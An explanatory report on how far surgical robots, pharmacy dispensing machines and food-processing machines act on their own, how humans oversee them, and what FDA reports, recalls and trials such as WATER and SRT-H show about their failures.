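# Robots and AI in surgery, medication dispensing and food processing: what they can do alone and where human oversight is still needed

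## What autonomy and oversight mean in physical work

The autonomy of a machine that does physical work is the share of a task that it decides and carries out without a person. Human oversight of that share means approving an action before it happens, watching it happen, or checking the result afterwards. Both ideas apply to a robot that mills bone for a knee implant, a pharmacy machine that picks and counts tablets, and a blade in a meat plant that follows a line computed from a scan. Because these machines share their work with people, it helps to ask which parts of the job the machine has taken over and what a person can still do when one of those parts goes wrong.

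### The four steps of a task

A physical task involves sensing the situation, deciding what to do, acting, and checking the result. A machine may do some of these steps and a person the others.

During a gallbladder removal, the surgeon closes the cystic duct, the tube that drains the gallbladder, with small clips and then cuts it. Sensing means finding the duct in the camera image. Deciding means confirming that this tube is the cystic duct, not the nearby main bile duct, and choosing where the clips go. Acting means squeezing each clip shut with an instrument. Somebody then checks that the clips span the whole duct before anyone cuts it. A robot could place a clip where the surgeon had marked, which would automate the acting, but the surgeon would still do the deciding.

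The work is split differently in a pharmacy, where a machine can read the prescription, pick the product and count the tablets, while a pharmacist decides whether the medicine suits the patient and checks the finished package. In carcass trimming, a scanner may measure the carcass, software may calculate the cut and a blade may make it, so the worker further down the line only checks the result.

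An international technical report on medical equipment describes autonomy through four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022, *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*). Separating the first two is useful because a machine can generate options and leave the choice to a person. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) proposes roughly that arrangement. The AI model suggests movements, tracks tissue and tools, and carries out small manoeuvres within approved limits. The surgeon chooses the task and can override or stop the system at any moment.

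Handing one step to a machine also changes the steps left to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) makes the general point that automation changes what people do and does not simply replace them. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a slide presentation from the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists the risk that people who handle a device less may lose track of the patient's condition and become less able to step in.

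### Two scales of autonomy

Medical robots, unlike road vehicles, had no standard scale of automation, so Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed one with six levels in *Medical robotics*. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea into the Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR) scale in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*. They grade each robot by its most autonomous capability, according to who generates, selects, executes and monitors the surgical actions.

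| Level | Yang and colleagues | LASR (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | The machine follows the user's commands. Teleoperated robots belong here. | No robot takes part. The surgeon does everything. |
| 1: robot assistance | The person has continuous control. The robot gives mechanical guidance or assistance. | The surgeon directly and continuously controls every movement. The robot supports, for instance through teleoperation, tremor filtering or limits on motion. |
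| 2: task autonomy | The person starts a specific task. The robot performs it while the person monitors. | The robot executes and monitors preprogrammed actions that the surgeon selects. The surgeon supplies the information that they require. |
| 3: conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies. The person selects one, or approves one that the robot has selected. | The robot proposes strategies for this patient. The surgeon selects or revises, and the robot executes and monitors the approved plan. |
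| 4: high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision. | The robot generates plans, selects the best and executes it once the surgeon approves. It can finish without further help, but may request it. |
| 5: full autonomy | The robot performs an entire operation and needs no human. | The robot plans and operates without prior approval and handles all adverse conditions. The surgeon may still intervene. |

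The step from Level 1 to Level 2 is fairly clear on both scales. At Level 1 a person steers the robot throughout, while at Level 2 the person sets a task and starts it. In Yang and colleagues' example of Level 2, a surgeon indicates where a row of stitches should go and then monitors the robot as it sews. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* describes dental implant robots at both levels. With a Level 1 system, the clinician holds the drill and the robot's arm restricts where the drill can go. A Level 2 system drills by itself, following a plan. Some need the clinician to position the arm in the mouth first, and others reach the site on their own.

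The scales differ on other points. A robot whose instruments a surgeon moves from a console is Level 0 according to Yang and colleagues but Level 1 according to LASR. The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 has also shifted. Yang and colleagues put a robot at Level 3 if it selects a strategy and a person approves it. Read strictly, Lee and colleagues' definitions put that arrangement at Level 4 and keep Level 3 for robots that leave the surgeon to select or revise the strategy.

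Published papers apply the autonomy levels inconsistently, so a level number means little unless the scale is given with it. Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, credit the scale to Yang's group but take their counts from Lee's review. The large Level 1 group in those counts therefore includes teleoperated robots that Yang's group would have put at Level 0. Lee and colleagues place TSolution One, a robot that mills bone to a patient-specific plan while the surgeon watches, at Level 3, but Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, call the same kind of bone milling a level-4 action. Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, writes that robot-assisted surgery has reached Level 4, whereas Shahid and colleagues report no Level 4 device in clinical use. They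 probably differ partly because they count different things, since Jacobs cites an autonomous gallbladder removal by a research system.

An autonomy level leaves out a lot, even when the scale is named. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* argues that autonomy belongs to individual tasks within a procedure, and it rarely extends to the whole procedure. The level also doesn't measure risk, which Lee and colleagues concede depends on the procedure. A heart pacemaker, for example, senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved. Gumbs and colleagues describe this as level 5 "in all but name", yet the pacemaker's job is narrow and doctors have long accepted it. An FDA discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI has one axis for how autonomously a function operates and another for the harm a wrong output could do, according to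 *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

*The robotic PIANO*, a review of human factors in robotic surgery, recommends that developers state not only each automated function's level of autonomy but also the conditions it requires, how it can fail, how it hands over to a person, and who may override it and is accountable for it. This additional information is more useful than the level for deciding whether to trust a particular machine.

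### Three forms of oversight

Under prior approval, which writers on AI often call "human in the loop", the machine may not act until a person agrees. Under live supervision, or "human on the loop", the machine acts while a person watches and can stop it. In later review, a person checks results or samples after the machine has acted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" for a similar arrangement, in which people set objectives and examine overall performance.

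In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give four conditions for effective oversight: the person needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Someone whose stop button is broken lacks the power to change what happens. The paper's term for such a button is a "pseudo-option", because it only seems to give the person a choice. Control over one's own actions includes paying attention, so oversight also fails if the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander, even if the button works and the person means well.

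These conditions translate into time, information, and the ability to stop or undo, and each form of oversight needs them in a different mix.

Prior approval requires that the person have time to review each action, information beyond the machine's own proposal, and the freedom to refuse. A surgeon who sees only the proposed cut, for example, has little to judge it by. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), describes how oversight failed in Poland's employment service, where software sorted job seekers into categories and advisers had the authority to overrule it. Heavy workloads and inadequate training made this difficult, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A pharmacist with a long queue could face similar obstacles. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates approval of each decision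 as the strongest but slowest form of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high.

A person supervising a machine live has to pay continuous attention, see clearly what it is doing, and be able to stop it in time. They also need a way to tell a bad action from one that is only unusual. Otherwise they either interrupt constantly or learn to let unusual actions pass.

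Reviewing a machine's work afterward requires a good record of what it did and a way to correct mistakes. A pharmacy can replace a wrong package before the patient collects it, and a food plant can hold or recall a batch. Reviewing a surgical video may protect the next patient, but it comes too late to prevent harm to the patient in the video.

An organisation can combine the three forms of oversight. A surgeon may approve a bone-milling plan, watch the robot mill, and later review the results of many such operations. EDPS (2026) recommends matching oversight to risk, with more formal and fail-safe arrangements where the possible harm is high and lighter ones where it is low.

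### Materials, reversibility and time

Much of the thinking about human oversight comes from administrative decisions, such as those about welfare payments, loans and exam grades. These decisions can do great harm, but a person can usually review the software's output before it takes effect, and can often reverse the decision afterwards. In physical work, there is less time for review and the effects are harder to reverse.

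Physical work also often involves material that is not uniform. Soft tissue deforms under an instrument and varies from patient to patient, and according to Shahid and colleagues, conventional control methods do not capture this variation well. Methods that suit bone, which holds its shape, do not work well on soft tissue. Agler's presentation likewise warns that autonomous systems may fail to adapt to unusual anatomy or a sudden change in the patient. Carcasses also differ in size and shape. Tablets of one product are nearly identical, so a machine can count them much more easily than it can find a duct.

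Reversibility is how fully someone can undo an action, and how much effort or money that takes. Moon Surgical's Maestro, a system in Agler's presentation, recognises surgical instruments and moves the camera by itself to keep a chosen one in the centre of the picture. If it follows the wrong instrument, the surgeon can move the camera back. If the wrong duct is cut, a surgeon may be able to repair it but cannot return it to its earlier state. An action can also become irreversible as the work proceeds. A wrong bottle of tablets is easy to replace at the pharmacy counter, but the mistake cannot be undone once the patient has swallowed them. A badly placed cut on a carcass mostly costs money, unless it spreads contamination to meat that people will eat.

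Time to intervene is the interval between the first sign of trouble and the harm. Live supervision can prevent the harm only if

*time to notice + time to decide + time for the machine to stop < time until harm.*

Agler lists as a separate risk that the machine may execute an error before the user can interrupt it. Closer supervision does not help much if the movement is over before a person can react, so the remedies have to be designed into the machine. Engineers can slow it down, set limits it cannot cross, or make it pause for approval before an irreversible step. Approving that one step, and supervising the rest of the task live, takes far less time than approving every movement.

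Another remedy is for the machine to request human help. In *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that clinical robots should slow down, stop or hand back control when confidence falls, sensor readings conflict, the patient shows discomfort or the task leaves its planned boundaries. The LASR definition of Level 4 includes a similar request to the surgeon. EDPS is sceptical of relying on this because automated systems are often poor at assessing their own limits, and a system that does register high uncertainty may have no way to pass the decision to a person. Stopping is also not always safe in surgery. If a robot stops halfway through closing a bleeding vessel, the surgeon is left with an emergency.

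### Wrong instructions and wrong execution

Suppose a prescriber enters 10 mg when she meant 1 mg. The dispensing machine picks the 10 mg tablets, counts them exactly and prints a matching label, correctly carrying out a wrong instruction. If she had entered 1 mg and the machine had picked the 10 mg tablets anyway, the error would be the machine's. The patient receives the same tablets in both cases, but the two errors need different checks. Comparing the tablets with the prescription, however carefully, catches only the machine's error. To catch the prescriber's error, a person or a program needs information about the patient.

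The same split applies to the other two examples. A surgical robot may place a clip accurately on a duct the surgeon misidentified, or miss a duct the surgeon identified correctly. A trimming machine may follow a cut line set for a different product, or its blade may drift off the correct line.

Some errors occur even when the plan is sound and the robot follows it accurately. Before a robot mills bone, staff must do registration, which matches the scan and the plan to the actual position of the patient's body. If the match is off by a few millimetres, the robot cuts in the wrong place. Its own position readings would look normal because they contain the same error. Only a check against something outside the system, such as a visible landmark on the bone, would reveal it.

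At Level 2 on the LASR scale, the surgeon supplies the information the robot needs to plan its action, so a wrong instruction is normally a human mistake. From Level 3 upwards, the machine proposes the plan, so it can produce the wrong instruction itself and then carry it out precisely. EDPS uses IBM's Watson for Oncology, software that recommended cancer treatments but did not carry them out, to show how the person meant to check such a proposal can fail to stop a bad one. The software suggested chemotherapy that did not suit some patients' conditions. Its providers relied on oncologists to catch such errors, but many of the doctors lacked the time, the tools or the understanding of the system to challenge it.

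## Surgical systems in use today and how they fail

Surgeons control every movement of most surgical robots on the US market. Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 FDA records and identified 49 surgical robots cleared for sale between 2015 and December 2023, including older machines that gained new capabilities in those years. They placed 42 of the 49 (86%) at LASR Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. The three at Level 3 are TSolution One, which mills bone for hip and knee implants; iSR'obot Mona Lisa, which positions the needle guide for prostate biopsies; and ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles for transplants. The FDA first cleared all three between 2011 and 2015, so every robot in the study that was first cleared after 2015 is at Level 1 or 2.

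The count ends in December 2023. Shahid and colleagues, writing in August 2026, name the same three devices at Level 3, but they rely on Lee's review, so their list doesn't show whether any newer devices have been cleared. The count also covers only machines that fit a definition of a surgical robot. Gumbs and colleagues point to laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. Radiosurgery machines similarly deliver a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain while a clinician supervises. Neither is among Lee's Level 2 and Level 3 devices, so the count understates how much work machines already do on tissue by themselves.

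Little of the autonomy in the 49 robots comes from machine learning. Only two manufacturers reported machine-learning features to the FDA, and the features helped with tasks such as registration, camera control and measurement. Three more advertised such features on their websites, but the FDA summaries do not mention them. Nineteen of the 49 robots had clinical test data, including all three at Level 3 but only 13 of the 42 at Level 1.

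### Teleoperation

The best-known Level 1 robot is da Vinci, made by Intuitive Surgical. The team inserts a camera and instruments through small incisions and attaches them to the robot's arms. The surgeon sits at a console away from the operating table, looks at a magnified three-dimensional picture and moves two hand controls. A computer filters out tremor, scales the movements down and moves the instrument tips to match. An assistant stays beside the patient to change instruments.

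The surgeon decides what to cut, where and when, and the computer only converts the surgeon's hand movements into movements of the robot's joints. The surgeon can stop the instruments by holding still or by looking up from the viewer, which disengages the controls, and the team also has an emergency stop button. If the robot fails, the team takes the instruments out and finishes by ordinary keyhole or open surgery, which works only if someone in the room can still operate that way.

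Teleoperation creates its own problems. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026), a review of lawsuits and complications, lists the loss of touch, slower communication with the bedside team, and later recognition of bleeding or a perforated organ because the surgeon sits apart from the patient. Most surgeons at a console still judge by eye how hard they are pulling. Keenan and colleagues write that only the newest da Vinci model, released in 2024, lets the surgeon feel force through the controls, but that seems too strict, since Lee and colleagues list force feedback among the features of a rival system, Senhance.

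### Robots that carry out a plan

Bone-cutting robots follow a plan made before the first cut. In a hip replacement, the surgeon grinds the socket to shape with a rotating tool called a reamer and presses a metal cup into it. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual robotic version. Software uses a CT scan of the patient to work out the size and position of the implant, how deep to ream and where to cut the thigh bone. In the operating room, the surgeon fixes pins or screws to the pelvis and thigh bone, and the team performs registration. The robotic arm then helps to prepare the socket and place the cup.

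Products differ in how much of the cutting the robot does. With Stryker's Mako, the surgeon holds and pushes the tool while the arm resists any movement outside the planned boundary. Releasing the trigger stops the cutting. Mako is a "semi-active" system and fits the LASR definition of Level 1 because the robot limits the surgeon's movements without making its own. TSolution One is "fully active". Its software designs a plan for the patient's anatomy, which the surgeon revises or approves. The robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches the tool and a monitor, ready to press a stop button.

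Both products depend on registration. Suppose the plan calls for a cut at position *p* in the scan. Registration supplies a rotation *R* and a shift *t* that convert positions in the scan into positions in the room, so the tool should go to

*x = Rp + t.*

If the software has estimated a slightly wrong rotation *R′* and shift *t′*, the tool goes to *R′p + t′* and misses by

*error = (R′ − R)p + (t′ − t).*

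A 2 mm error in the shift puts every cut 2 mm from where it should be. The displacement from a rotation error grows with distance from the point the plan turned around. With a 2° error, a cut 20 mm from that point lands 0.7 mm off, and a cut 100 mm away lands 3.5 mm off. The implant may also sit up to 2° from its intended angle. As with any registration error, the robot's display would look normal.

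A surgeon can check the alignment by touching a visible landmark on the bone with a tracked probe and seeing whether the screen shows the probe in the same place. If the alignment is rotated, the error grows with distance from the turning point, so a landmark near that point may match well while the planned cut is several millimetres out. Checking several widely spaced points, including some near the cut, is safer.

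A registration that was accurate at the start can also go wrong later. A camera tracks the bone using markers attached to the pins. If someone knocks a marker, the software treats this as bone movement and shifts the plan to match.

Graefe and colleagues looked for such problems in 521 adverse event reports on robotic hip replacement that the FDA received from 2017 to 2021. In 12 events, the team could not complete registration, which is a safer failure because the robot has not yet cut anything. In seven, the software did not match the patient's anatomy, and in 11, the cup sat deeper or shallower in the bone than the screen showed. A registration error could cause that difference in depth, but so could a loose marker or a bent tool, and the cause cannot be determined from the reports. In another 20 events, nobody noticed until after the operation that the cup was at the wrong angle. Four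 reports describe a plan for the wrong side of the body, which even perfect registration would not correct.

### The prostate water jet and the WATER trial

AquaBeam, made by Procept BioRobotics, applies the same idea to soft tissue, treating benign enlargement of the prostate, which can block the flow of urine. As *Updates in Urologic Robot Assisted Surgery* describes the procedure, the surgeon inspects the bladder, passes the water-jet probe through the urethra and anchors the arm that holds it. The surgeon then plans what to remove using images from an ultrasound probe in the rectum. A jet of unheated salt water rotates and moves back and forth to cut the planned volume, running only while the surgeon presses a foot pedal. Afterward, the surgeon controls the bleeding with electric cautery or an inflated balloon.

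The surgeon chooses the tissue, and the machine determines how to move the jet to remove it. Lee and colleagues rate this Level 2. The surgeon draws the plan on an ultrasound image taken during the operation, so the team avoids the registration error that can come from matching an earlier CT scan to the patient. The image must still line up with the jet, and the prostate must not move after the surgeon draws the plan.

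The randomised WATER trial compared the jet with transurethral resection of the prostate (TURP), the standard operation, in which a surgeon shaves the tissue away by hand with an electrically heated wire loop. According to *WATER versus WATER II 2-Year Update*, the trial was double-blind and enrolled men at 17 centres between November 2015 and December 2016. The men were aged 45 to 80 and had moderate to severe symptoms and prostates of 30 to 80 cm³. The investigators excluded men who took blood thinners, had severe heart or vascular disease or had already had prostate surgery. Of the 181 men treated, 116 had the water jet and 65 had TURP.

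*A Narrative Review of Robotic Aquablation in Benign Prostatic Hyperplasia Care* reports that after two years the men's symptom scores had improved almost equally, by 14.7 points with the jet and 14.9 with TURP. Cutting took 4 minutes with the jet and 27 with TURP, according to *Pharmacological and interventional treatment of benign prostatic obstruction*. Setup and planning used up most of the time saved, so the whole procedure took 33 minutes with the jet and 36 with TURP.

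*Complication Profile and Safety Outcomes of Aquablation in the Management of BPH* reports that 26% of men treated with the jet had complications counted in the main safety measure, compared with 42% of men treated with TURP. The difference came from lasting problems of the mildest grade, such as incontinence and loss of normal ejaculation or erection, which affected 7% of men after the jet and 25% after TURP. The rate of more severe complications did not differ significantly.

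Longer follow-up does not clearly show which treatment is more durable, because so few men needed another treatment. At two years, 4.3% of the jet group (five men) and 1.5% of the TURP group (one man) had needed one. At five years the order had reversed, with 6% of the jet group (seven men) and 12.3% of the TURP group (eight men).

*WATER versus WATER II 5‐year update* also reports that 14 of the 17 centres had no earlier experience with the jet, which is some evidence that a machine-made cut depends less on practice than a hand-made one. However, the two groups differed both in the cutting method (water or hot wire) and in whether the cut was guided by machine or by hand. WATER therefore shows that the whole procedure compares well with TURP in selected men, but not how much of the result comes from automation.

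Bleeding is the water jet's main weakness. Unlike a hot wire, cold water does not seal small vessels as it cuts, so the surgeon has to close them afterwards. In the WATER trial, only one man in the jet group (0.9%) needed a blood transfusion, but the trial excluded men on blood thinners and men with very large prostates. In broader groups of patients, some with prostates of up to 154 mL, 2.1% to 2.5% needed one. *Minimally invasive treatments for benign prostatic hyperplasia* calls bleeding the most common serious adverse event of the treatment. It cites a 2021 study of more than 2,000 patients in which the transfusion rate was 0.8% once surgeons routinely cauterised the bladder neck, which they still do by hand.

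### Software that locates instruments and labels tissue

Some surgical software guides the surgeon without moving any instruments. A navigation system, like a bone robot, starts with a scan and registration. It then tracks the tip of the surgeon's instrument and shows its position as a point on the scan. The surgeon decides where to go, moves the instrument, and can ignore the display or switch it off.

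Ignoring the navigation display is harder in practice. Surgeons use it in places such as the sinuses, where thin bone separates the instrument from the brain, the eye and major arteries. They consult it because an endoscope, a thin tube with a camera, shows the surface in front of it but not what lies behind the bone. A point drawn a few millimetres from its true position can therefore lead to an injury even though no machine has moved. The same registration arithmetic applies as for a milling robot, except that the surgeon carries out the misplaced plan by hand.

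Other programs label the live camera image. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* (Pescio, Marzola and colleagues, 2026) reviews software that outlines organs and instruments in the video, or highlights the loose connective tissue through which a surgeon can cut safely. For gallbladder removal, some programs score whether the surgeon has exposed the anatomy well enough to place the clips. For certain structures, the best models match or outperform most human raters.

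The same studies report that the models can miss anatomy partly hidden by blood, fat or an instrument, which is when a surgeon most needs help. Pescio and colleagues warn that a model trained at a single hospital may do worse with another hospital's equipment and patients. An incorrect label on the screen may also mislead a surgeon who would have judged correctly without it, a form of automation bias.

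### What the failure reports contain

The FDA collects adverse event reports on medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events, and clinicians and patients can report voluntarily.

The most complete analysis for da Vinci, Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016), is now old, but Keenan and colleagues still take their figures from it. It found 10,624 reports for 2000 to 2013, over an estimated 1.75 million operations, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. From 2007 onwards, the rate of reported deaths and injuries stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments falling into the patient made up 14.7% of reports, electrical arcing 10.5%, instruments activating unintentionally 8.6% and system or software errors 5%. In about one event in ten, the team had to restart the system,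 switch to another technique or reschedule the operation. Most of these are failures of instruments, wiring and insulation, which is expected because da Vinci makes no surgical decisions.

Newer da Vinci figures are harder to use. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot*, gathered 4,568 MAUDE reports from 2013 to 2023 and labelled 2,084 of them (46%) as involving harm to the patient. Deaths and injuries made up about 14% of the earlier reports, but the difference does not show that the robot became more dangerous. Li and colleagues gathered the reports to train a program that sorts text, they used their own definition of harm, and nothing indicates that their set is complete. One of their examples of harm is a report of a patient who died after the surgeon misidentified the anatomy and cut an artery, although the robot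 may have worked perfectly.

For orthopaedic robots, the 521 hip reports, which contain 546 separate events, show more clearly which failures matter during an operation. The table lists some of these events alongside those that made surgeons abandon the robot and finish by hand.

| Type of event (hip robots, 2017–2021) | Events reported | Events linked to finishing by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Broken or faulty hardware | 304 | 4 |
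| Inaccurate cup placement | 63 | 11 |
| Software failure, including failed registration | 52 | 32 |
| Inaccurate reaming | 32 | 12 |
| Unexpected robot movement | 12 | 8 |

Broken hardware is the most common problem in the reports, but the team can usually replace a part such as a snapped handle and continue, with an average delay of about 12 minutes. When the software fails, the surgeon often can no longer trust the robot's position, and in most of these cases the team stopped using the robot. In 18 of the reaming events, the tool went outside its boundary, which the robotic arm is meant to prevent. Seventy-seven reports described an injury to the patient, and 38 described a further intervention.

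None of these numbers is a failure rate. The number of reports depends on three things:

*reports = operations × true event rate × share of events that someone reports.*

MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports, includes only the events that people report. Researchers could estimate the number of da Vinci operations, but the share of events reported remains unknown. If hospitals and manufacturers reported half of all deaths and injuries, the true rate of deaths and injuries would be about 167 per 100,000 operations. If they reported a tenth, it would be about 830. Graefe and colleagues quote the FDA's warning that "the incidence or prevalence of an event cannot be determined" from the database. They add that one observer may report a software fault that another would not.

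The reports do not establish cause either. A report may describe a complication that would also have happened with hand-held instruments. Several reports may concern the same event, and there is no comparison group of patients who had the operation without a robot, so the database cannot be used to judge whether operating with the robot is safer. It is useful for learning how a machine can fail, since a single credible report of a reamer leaving its boundary is enough to show that this can happen.

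Court cases are a different sample of events, biased towards severe injuries and injuries that can be blamed on someone. Keenan and colleagues found that most of the claims in 61 US malpractice cases from 2006 to 2021 concerned human error, not a defective device. An exception was a gallbladder operation in which a robotic arm reportedly moved by itself and cut the patient's liver. The case settled for $700,000, but the settlement doesn't establish what went wrong.

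### The TruDi sinus navigation system

A public dispute over how to interpret such reports began in early 2026 with Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. The investigation concerned TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses.

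In the product's roughly three years on the market before that change, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were inside the patient's head. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose. In another case the surgeon punctured the base of the skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

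Both stroke patients sued in Texas. One suit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon during an operation in June 2022. The other, over an operation in May 2023, claims that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology and wanted AI partly as a marketing tool. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and a court order restricts access to some of the supporting material.

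Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a surgeon was using TruDi when something went wrong. Integra said "there is no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and the injuries.

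The rise from eight reports to at least 100 is large enough to investigate, but it does not by itself show that the AI is at fault. Reuters gives no figures for how many operations used TruDi before and after 2021, and growing sales would raise the number of reports even if the risk per operation stayed the same. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt people to report. The two stroke cases involved the same surgeon, who had worked as a paid consultant for Acclarent, so they cannot distinguish the system's performance from the way that surgeon used it.

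If the system did show instruments in the wrong place, the cause could be poor registration, a tracking fault or the new software, and only the software would involve machine learning. To tell these apart, investigators would need the system's logs, the software version used in each operation and an independent record of where the instrument was, such as a later scan showing the injury. The lack of proof in the database, which Integra cites, is weak evidence that the device is safe, because the database cannot prove causes.

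TruDi is one of many AI-enabled devices with reports against them. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of devices that use AI. At least 115 of these mention a problem with software, algorithms or programming. The rest may have nothing to do with AI, or the people who filed them may have had no way to know whether AI was involved.

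### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Recalls are stronger evidence than adverse event reports because they mean a manufacturer or regulator has identified a problem that needs correcting. A company can often carry out a recall by repairing the device or updating its software, without taking the product off the market.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall records and linked 60 of them (6.3%) to 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the events. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the proportion for all devices that took the same route to market, which does not require a trial on patients. Devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95%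 confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

A newer study gives weaker support for that last result. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that 43 (4.8%) were recalled, after a median of 458 days. Companies recalled 7.8% of devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one. After adjustment for other device features, the recall risk was 1.39 times as high for devices with missing information about clinical studies, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no effect. Neither study can show that more testing would have prevented the recalls, because companies that run trials may also build better products.

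Ren and colleagues found a clearer difference in recall rates between standalone software and software that is part of a physical device. Companies recalled 14 of 664 standalone programs (2.1%) and 29 of 239 combined products (12.1%). The adjusted risk of recall was about 4.5 times as high for combined products (interval 1.9 to 10.7). Devices with reported problems in how people used them also had a higher risk of recall, although that estimate was very uncertain.

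Of the 903 devices in this sample, 692 are for radiology. Surgical robots and navigation systems could have a quite different recall rate, but they also combine software with hardware.

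## Robots that learn to operate on soft tissue

For a bone-milling robot, the rotation *R* and shift *t* found by registration hold for every point on the bone. In soft tissue, each point also moves by an amount of its own, so a point *p* in the scan ends up at

*x = Rp + t + u(p, time),*

where *u* is the local displacement. It changes when the patient breathes, when an instrument pulls on the organ and when a cut releases tension. Surgeons have no routine way to measure *u* throughout an organ during an operation, so a plan made in advance soon stops matching the tissue.

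Bleeding and hidden anatomy add to the difficulty. Blood can cover the target within seconds, and important structures often lie under fat and connective tissue until the surgeon exposes them. Unlike a ridge on a bone, a landmark on an organ can move, change shape or disappear from view. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that soft tissue is viscoelastic, so its response depends on how fast and for how long an instrument pulls on it.

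Practising in a simulator only partly solves the problem. *Adaptive Control of the Redundant Axis of a Surgical Robot* describes an earlier experiment in which Thananjeyan's group trained a program in simulation to stretch and cut soft material. The program cut accurately, but real material did not always behave like simulated material, and in some runs the material tangled or deformed in unwanted ways.

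One way round this is to mark the tissue. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which a team at Johns Hopkins University presented in 2022, sewed intestine together in living pigs. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of later work, STAR followed a hand-written sequence of steps. A special endoscope tracked near-infrared markers, which gave the intestine the fixed landmarks it lacks, and software planned the stitches on a three-dimensional surface. HuffPost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο χειρουργείο* notes that STAR needed more preparation than newer systems and was less able to adapt when the tissue changed.

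In imitation learning, people record many examples of a task, and engineers use the recordings to train a policy, a model that turns camera images and sensor readings into movements. This requires no markers or hand-written sequence, and nobody has to write rules for what a duct looks like or how far to pull it. But the policy learns only from the situations in the recordings, and its behaviour in other situations is hard to predict.

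### SRT-H and the pig gallbladders

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known surgical result of this kind. Its system carried out the clipping and cutting phase of a gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data, and completed all eight without a person correcting it. The tests were ex vivo, on tissue outside the body, so nothing bled or moved with breathing. The ZME Science headline *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* is wrong about the "zero help" and about the "full operation", since the system performed only one phase.

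The phase consists of 17 tasks. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, places three clips on one tube (usually the cystic duct) and cuts it, then does the same with the other tube (usually the cystic artery). The instrument returns to a starting position after every clip and every cut, and these returns make up eight of the 17 tasks.

Two policies control the robot. Every three seconds, the high-level policy takes the five latest endoscope images and produces a verbal instruction for the next task, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also produces a corrective instruction, such as "move the right gripper away from me", and a true-or-false correction flag. The low-level policy receives the corrective instruction if the flag is true and the task instruction if it is false. It combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and from small cameras on the instruments to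 generate roughly the next two seconds of movement.

In one video on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier is about to close around both tubes when the high-level policy issues a correction. The instrument shifts, and the clip goes onto one tube. In other videos, the clip applier overshoots or the grasper misses the gallbladder, and the system recovers in the same way.

Because the instructions are in words, a person can give them too. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the system responds to spoken corrections such as "move the left arm a bit to the left". A supervisor could correct the robot this way without taking over the controls, if the error develops slowly enough for a spoken correction to come in time.

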